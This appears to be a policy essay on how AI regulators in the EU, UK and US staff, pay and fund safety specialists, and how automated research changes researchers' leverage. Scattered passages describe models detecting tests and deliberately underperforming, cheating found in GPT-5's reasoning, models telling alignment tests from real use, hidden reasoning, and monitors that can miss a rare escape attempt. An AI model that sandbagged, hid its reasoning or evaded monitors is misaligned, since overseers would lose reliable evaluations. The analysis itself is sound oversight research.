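Regulators need safety specialists too, to judge whether a developer has met a binding requirement. A regulator that can't hire them can still collect documents and impose fines, but it will struggle to tell strong evidence of safety from weak evidence, which makes the requirement less strict in practice.

### How a law weakens without specialists

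Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, because 30 testers tried for two weeks and failed. A specialist would ask whether the testers knew how to get the most out of the model, and whether the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. An official without that background can check only that the report arrived on time and contains every required section.

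A regulator short of specialists may choose rules that anyone can check, such as a filing deadline or a limit on the computing operations used in training. These rules are easy to enforce but only loosely related to danger, since a company could train a dangerous model just below the limit. The regulator could instead keep a demanding rule and accept the company's own judgement that it has complied, but then the binding requirement would work much like a voluntary commitment.

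When a regulator has too few specialists, breaking the law also costs developers less. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can be fined €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in revenue could save $400 million by skipping a required safeguard, but would be fined $1.2 billion if caught. The regulator has ten specialists, enough for two teams that each review four of the 20 models on the market every year, so there is a 40 per cent chance that it reviews this developer's model. If a review finds the missing safeguard half the time, the expected fine is $240 million, which is less than the developer saves. With 20 specialists, the expected fine rises to $480 million and exceeds the saving.

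The real deterrent is probably stronger, because a regulator would review the riskiest models first and the EU can also order a model off the market. But companies know roughly how many people a regulator employs, so they can make this kind of estimate themselves.

The European Commission first used its investigative powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests that covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and another that went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Judging the answers about safety takes a specialist, but checking whether a summary is missing does not. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

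Most investigations begin with documents, so starting there is not a sign of weakness. A Commission official also told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. That could be sensible or too deferential, depending on whether the office has staff who can recognise when a developer's answer is inadequate.

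### Staff and pay at three public bodies

The AI Office has about 145 employees, but only around 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the number at 36, and tportal puts it at 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. This would double the team, but the figure is so close to the team's current size that AP may have meant the existing staff. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

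The team has had trouble recruiting, and Dagens PS attributes the slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay levels. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who has worked on telecommunications policy and mobile roaming charges, took over in January 2026. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal.

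Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises the government, but has no power to regulate. On its website, it reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The AI Security Institute pays its researchers outside the civil service's usual framework for digital jobs. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offers £65,000 to £145,000 a year. At the top level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The institute may hire people of any nationality, and accepts some on secondment (a temporary loan from another employer).

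The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a loan that raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million in 2026, and puts the British budget at almost six times that amount. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

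NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) lists a research job at CAISI paying between $121,785 and $197,200. CAISI can hire quickly under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. Other conditions may put people off. In a job notice, CAISI asks recruits to pass a drug test and disclose their finances every year. They may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless officials certify in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. The appointment can be extended to four years without a new competition.

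CAISI has also lost two directors. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced three months later that he was leaving, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

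| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 36 on the most powerful models, 145 in total | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total |
| Yearly funding | Part of the Commission's budget | £66 million, before the new £120 million | $10 million, plus a loan |
| Top advertised research salary | Set by general EU pay scales | £145,000 | $197,200 |
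| Hiring rules | Rigid pay levels | Special allowance, open to any nationality | Fast hiring, possible one-year trial |
| Leadership | No permanent head of the team until January 2026 | Interim director | Two directors gone in 2026, none permanent since |

The British institute's top salary is about $193,000 (at $1.33 to the pound), almost the same as CAISI's. Both are less than half the $445,000 that OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher, and neither comes with shares.

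A bigger budget alone would let CAISI hire more specialists but not offer the best ones more, because most federal salaries are legally capped at $197,200. If benefits add 30 per cent to that salary, $10 million would pay for 39 specialists and leave nothing for computing power. If CAISI matched OpenAI's $445,000, the same money would pay for 17. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

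### How the British institute recruited senior researchers

The British and American bodies offer similar top salaries, so pay cannot explain why the British one has been much better at recruiting. The British body's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until a change of role in September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team.

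Part of the explanation is steady funding, which also pays for computing power. Another part is that the institute can offer access to unreleased models from several companies. A safety researcher at OpenAI can study OpenAI's next model but would not normally see Anthropic's.

Its staff can also publish. Schneier on Security cites research finding that industry jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20 per cent less than similar jobs that forbid it. If the same discount applied here, someone who could earn $445,000 at OpenAI would accept about $356,000 at an institute that let them publish. That is still far above $193,000, so the freedom to publish accounts for only part of the difference.

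Influence over the government may account for more of it. Leung was the Prime Minister's AI adviser while she worked at the institute. In September she became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. A researcher who wants to affect what governments do about AI could reasonably consider this influence worth a large sum.

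CAISI once had some of the same attractions. It still employs Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and senior officials largely bypassed it when they decided whether to restrict new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Specialists who had accepted lower pay to publish and influence policy would have had good reason to reconsider working there.

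The EU could find the British approach hard to copy. The institute's staff do research, whereas the people who enforce the AI Act spend much of their time on company documents that they cannot publish. The institute has also needed only about 100 technical staff, and could choose those who cared most about the work. As with the cautious company described earlier, each further group of recruits may want more money than the last. The institute's hiring with the extra £120 million will show whether it can grow quickly on its present salaries.

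### Why universities have fewer independent experts

Governments that cannot hire enough specialists have often relied on professors. University researchers sit on advisory panels, check companies' published results and train the people regulators later recruit. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. These arrangements only work if enough people who understand frontier models don't work for the companies that make them.

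In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) warn that the pool of experts outside AI companies is shrinking. They describe colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for these companies, and call the resulting concentration of knowledge the "Silicon Tower". In their view, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Professors who stay also fall behind, because company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public.

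The best measurement of these departures comes from a 2025 study, cited by Schneier on Security, that used data from nearly seven million papers. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations. This ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how many people left. If one in 1,000 veterans moved, one in ten of the younger group did, but if only one in 100,000 veterans moved, the share of the younger group was one in 1,000.

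Young, highly cited researchers are the people most likely to notice a flaw in a company's tests, so losing them probably hurts a regulator more than losing the same number of average researchers. Their departure also leaves fewer teachers for the next generation.

AI safety research has also moved out of universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies and non-profits increasingly do this work, partly because they have more resources and can move faster. Non-profits such as METR are independent in some ways, but they need the companies' permission to see most of what matters. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about how AI is automating AI research never leaves the companies. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI published details of how it built and trained GPT-3, so a professor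 could study the methods without joining the company.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think universities should not try to match company salaries. They recommend raising pay for doctoral students and junior researchers, limiting raises for star professors, and promoting academics who advise governments. These changes would probably do more to keep future experts than to bring back people who already earn millions. Governments could also fund computing power for universities and require companies to give academic researchers access to their models.

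### What officials do when industry may hire them

People also move from regulators to the companies they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. One fear is that officials go easy on a company that might hire them later. But an ambitious official might enforce the law more strictly to demonstrate skill to future employers.

Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness partly by how much money the SEC recovered and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. Overall, lawyers who later left for private law firms had been tougher while at the SEC, which supports the idea that they were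 showing their skill. There was some evidence that a subset of them had been lenient.

The evidence on bank regulators is similar. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced careers through published CVs. More officials left for banks when enforcement was intense, presumably because banks then had greater need of people who understood the rules. The economists call this "regulatory schooling". If officials were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when enforcement was weak. Regulatory schooling carries a different risk, which is that officials may favour complicated rules that make their own knowledge more valuable.

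Lucca and his co-authors also found that regulators lost more staff during economic booms, and that highly educated employees had been staying for shorter periods. AI companies are booming, so an AI regulator might lose its best people even if none of them did favours for a company.

State and federal regulators in the United States take turns examining some of the same banks on a fixed schedule, which makes it easier to separate regulators' leniency from other influences. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency was related to their concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources. The study found no sign that it came from hopes of a job in banking.

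Patent examiners seem to behave differently. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. This lowered the quality of the patents the office issued.

On balance, the financial studies support the idea that officials enforce harder to show their skill, but AI regulation may be more like patent examination. An SEC lawyer argues cases in public and usually moves to a law firm, which wants somebody who can win. An AI evaluator often works with confidential data, and their next employer may be the developer whose model they are testing. Publishing evaluations would make it easier for others to notice leniency and for evaluators to build a reputation for being thorough. CAISI's evaluators lost that opportunity when the administration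 stopped publication.

A government could also make officials wait before joining a company they had regulated. But a waiting period, like a non-compete clause, could discourage candidates.

### Special pay and short appointments

The SEC's experience is some evidence that higher pay helps regulators keep staff. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress allowed it to pay more than ordinary federal agencies, as bank regulators already did. Departures then fell. The end of the dot-com boom had also reduced the number of good jobs elsewhere, so higher pay may explain only part of the drop.

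Special pay for AI specialists would cost little compared with what is at stake. Paying each of the 36 people supervising the most powerful models an extra €200,000 a year would cost the EU €7.2 million a year, less than half of the €15 million fine. The harder problem is political, because a technical specialist might then earn several times as much as their manager, and other officials could ask for the same. Britain's technical allowance partly avoids this because it leaves the base salary on a normal scale.

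Governments can also recruit specialists for short terms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that testers could easily earn more in the private sector and proposed recruiting talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. A researcher may accept a large pay cut for two years but not for a whole career, and they will arrive with recent knowledge of how companies build models.

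Short appointments waste time, however. A recruit who needs six months to become fully useful spends a quarter of a two-year appointment getting there, but only an eighth of a four-year one. Short appointments also create conflicts of interest. Someone on secondment from OpenAI who expects to return there should not review OpenAI's models, and might not be the right person to review Anthropic's either. But banning everyone who has worked in the industry would exclude many of the best candidates. The White House reportedly removed Burns because he had worked for Anthropic, although CAISI needs people with that kind of experience.

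### Charging companies for reviews

A regulator can pay for specialists by charging the companies it reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and spends them largely on reviewers. In return, it agreed to review deadlines, at first 12 months for most standard applications. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

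Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that the number of staff affected review times, whether fees or taxes paid for them. The main advantage of fees for an AI regulator would therefore be that they may be easier to obtain than money from Congress, which gave CAISI the same $10 million three years in a row.

Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker drug approval saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000. Faster AI safety reviews could have a worse balance of benefit to harm, because a single very dangerous model might harm people who never used it.

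The deadlines appear to have been the riskiest part of the arrangement. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs just before a deadline. These drugs more often had safety problems once on sale, including withdrawals and severe warnings. The deadlines may have cut short the final discussions in which reviewers would have raised doubts.

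An AI regulator could charge fees without promising deadlines. If five frontier developers each paid $20 million a year, they would provide the $100 million that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. For Anthropic, $20 million is little more than 1 per cent of what it spent on personnel in one quarter. The companies would probably still ask for a deadline, since they would be paying for a review that could delay their products. The fee would also have to be compulsory, because a regulator funded by only five companies would find it hard to rule against one that could stop paying.

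### Evaluators inside companies

A government could station its own evaluators at AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. METR's staff already work in a similar way at Anthropic, but by invitation. AP notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. A company could not send a government evaluator away so easily, and an evaluator who saw the work every day would depend less on the company's reports about itself.

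Bank supervision shows a weakness of this arrangement. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at the largest banks for years before the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, it asked David Beim of Columbia University to review what had gone wrong. His 2009 report found that examiners had been too deferential to the banks and that some had come to see matters from the bank's point of view. People who work in the same building as those they supervise, and depend on them for information, can lose their independence even if they aren't hoping for a job there.

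Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would reduce this risk, but they would have to learn new systems each time. It also takes many people, since the 30 specialists needed for teams at five developers would be almost as many as the EU has to supervise all the most powerful models.

Governments could do more with the specialists they have by sharing results. CAISI and the British institute have already agreed to share research and testing, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A test of whether a model can help make a virus gives the same result in London and Washington, so one government could run it for both if the developer let them exchange the details.

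Another approach is to regulate the evaluators. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. CAISI could then manage with fewer testers of its own, but it would still need some, because officials can't judge an auditor's work without being able to judge a developer's evidence. It would also be competing with the auditors to hire these people.

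## What happens as AI takes over research work

Companies, auditors and regulators would compete less for researchers if AI systems could do more of the research. At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI systems already write much of the code and help run experiments. How this affects researchers' bargaining power depends on which parts of the work still need a person.

### How much AI speeds up research

The best outside measurement comes from METR's 11-week review of Anthropic in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing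 power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If both estimates are right, Anthropic is working at twice its old pace, and would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The test scores alone are weaker evidence. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4 by allowing for a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR also relied on other evidence, but outsiders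 can't judge how much it adds because of Anthropic's redactions.

The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters for Anthropic's safety rules. The company planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company plausibly had, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since told investors it has.

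The companies' own figures measure how much they use AI, not how much it speeds up their progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, so any bias in their judgement would affect it.

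OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. This figure represents 24.8 hours of running time, often from several agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it does not show a threefold rise in research output.

Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than the test scores suggest. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They may be exaggerating, but even if they aren't, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI makes half the work of building a model 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.85 times faster. The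 unchanged half then takes 92 per cent of the time, so the people who do it become more important.

### If AI still needs a few experienced people

In this case, AI complements top researchers by making their decisions more productive. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this description. METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of AI doing so. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. In more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once.

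Suppose an experienced leader accounts for 20 per cent of the value of a team's work, mainly by choosing the right experiments. AI then triples the value of the team's work, and later learns to choose experiments almost as well as the leader.

| Situation | Value of the team's work | Leader's share | Loss if the leader leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | $50 million | 20% | $10 million |
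| AI carries out the experiments | $150 million | 20% | $30 million |
| AI also chooses most of them | $150 million | 2% | $3 million |

The leader's departure does more damage in the second situation than in the first, so the company has more reason to avoid a safety rule the leader dislikes. The company has less to lose than it did without AI only when the leader's share falls below about 7 per cent. Researchers' power could therefore rise for several years and then drop quickly.

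Higher pay would also make people more willing to move. In the stay-or-leave model, the researcher stays when there is no pause because moving costs $0.5 million. If both companies doubled their pay and that cost stayed the same, leaving would be worth $10.1 million and staying $10.0 million, so the researcher would leave even if no safety rule caused a pause.

AI can also replace some staff while making others more valuable. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If AI takes over more work of this kind, a protest by most of the workforce, like the one that brought back Sam Altman in 2023, would threaten the company less because AI could keep much of the work going. But the company would still be in trouble if the few people directing its training runs walked out, so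 their views on safety would matter much more than their colleagues'.

### If AI can replace them

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system could choose research directions as well as the best people, a company could adopt a strict safety requirement with less fear of resignations. The company would not need to offer large raises to keep researchers through a pause, and competitors would have less reason to bid for them.

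A departing researcher would probably also take a smaller share of the company's know-how, because more of it would be in the AI models and in the code and experiment records they use. But a thief who copied those models could gain far more than a competitor gains by hiring one engineer, so preventing theft would become more important and preventing poaching less so.

Researchers who want stricter rules would lose influence along with everyone else. As an example of that influence, Dario Amodei says he asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates mention a practice only to please Anthropic. Even sincere candidates would have little effect on a company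 that no longer needed to hire them.

Threats to resign also lose force as AI takes over research work. A researcher who resigned after that point could still warn the public, but the company would lose little by letting them go. Employees who want caution therefore have a reason to use their influence now to obtain protections that will outlast it, such as a law or a seat on the board.

Axios reported that some researchers already worry that AI will end their bargaining power. That worry could make them less willing to accept a pause at their own company. A pause that costs six months' earnings would take a tenth of the total from someone who expects five more years of high pay, but a quarter from someone who expects only two.

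An industry-wide pause could have the opposite effect if it also stopped automated research, because it would delay the researchers' replacement by AI and might leave them no worse off overall. Researchers would then have a self-interested reason to support the joint action that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted.

### Computing power as the scarce resource

If AI could do all the research, the number of experiments a company could run would depend mainly on its computing power. Anthropic has described a future in which computing power is the only limit on progress, according to The Decoder. Staff who resigned over a safety rule would not take that computing power with them, and a large data centre takes far longer to move than a person.

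Chips are also easier to count than talented researchers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and plausibly between 1.25 million and 2.2 million. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, while estimates of how many people can do frontier research vary much more.

A cautious company's competitors could still obtain more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A new company with enough money could rent some of the rest, and it would not need to recruit top researchers if AI had replaced them. A strict safety requirement would then have to cover companies that currently pose little threat because they lack experienced staff.

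Counting chips is also a poor way to tell how capable a particular model is. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in California's transparency act. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Automated research could make a lower threshold outdated too if it kept finding ways to train better models with less computing power.

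Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. Companies would not go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 compared with 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

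Companies can also easily redirect computing power from one model to another. In the week after OpenAI tightened its restrictions on Astra in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to Astra in the training work the company analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips. A rule on one dangerous model may therefore slow work on that model without slowing the company much. To slow research as a whole, a rule would have to cover the company's total computing power or what it may use that power for.

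### What a pause costs when competitors' AI keeps working

If AI replaced researchers, a company that paused alone would no longer risk losing them to competitors, but it could lose its lead faster. If a competitor's research has accelerated as much as METR thinks Anthropic's has, the competitor can make as much progress during a six-week pause as it once made in 12 weeks. A company whose lead equaled three months of work at the old pace would lose nearly all of it. If the competitor's AI also became better at research during the pause, the company could fall behind sooner.

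Anthropic has begun to accept some delays for the sake of safety. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the company delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

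The amount of research lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would help. Suppose it would raise research speed from 2 to 2.5 times the old pace. A 14-day wait would lose seven days' worth of work at the old pace, and a 90-day wait would lose 45. If Anthropic waited alone, it could absorb the 14-day delay much more easily than the 90-day one. Under a law, its American competitors would have to wait too.

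The newsletter's objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check that the delay happened. It also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors were not worried. But it gives Anthropic's researchers little reason to expect a large loss from a delay of this length.

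AI could also make a pause more useful. A company could assign its agents to safety research, and they would not quit to do work they preferred. If safety research went twice as fast, the company could do 12 weeks' worth in six. The gain may be smaller in practice, since METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and it is often hard to tell whether a safety method works.

### Using AI to check AI

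Evaluators can use AI to do more with few people. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests. A specialist would have needed far longer to read the same material. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the evaluators used AI mainly to analyse data. With teams of that size, 20 such reviews a year would take about 12 specialists, half as many as with teams of five. METR has not said how many people it would have needed without AI.

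Heavy use of AI is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. If CAISI had 39 specialists who worked 230 days a year, matching the median would cost about $5 million a year, half its regular budget, and matching the heaviest users would cost $63 million. A regulator that could not afford enough researchers might also be unable to afford enough computing power.

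AI companies can offer evaluators free use of their models, as Anthropic did for METR's review. METR accepts such help from several developers but no payment for its evaluations. Free use saves evaluators money but makes them depend on the companies for tools as well as access. A Claude model used to evaluate another Claude model might also fail to notice or report dangerous behaviour. An evaluator could use a competitor's model instead, although models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

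Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In research described in METR's *Notes*, AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test's situation looked fake. A model's written reasoning may become less informative as well. Kaplan acknowledges that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

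Human specialists can check an AI reviewer by reading a random sample of the records it approved. If they read 300 and find no problems, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the approved records contain a problem they would recognise. In a set of 100,000 records, that could still leave almost 1,000 with problems. Random checks are much more likely to catch an AI reviewer that often makes mistakes than one that misses a single serious attempt to escape human control.
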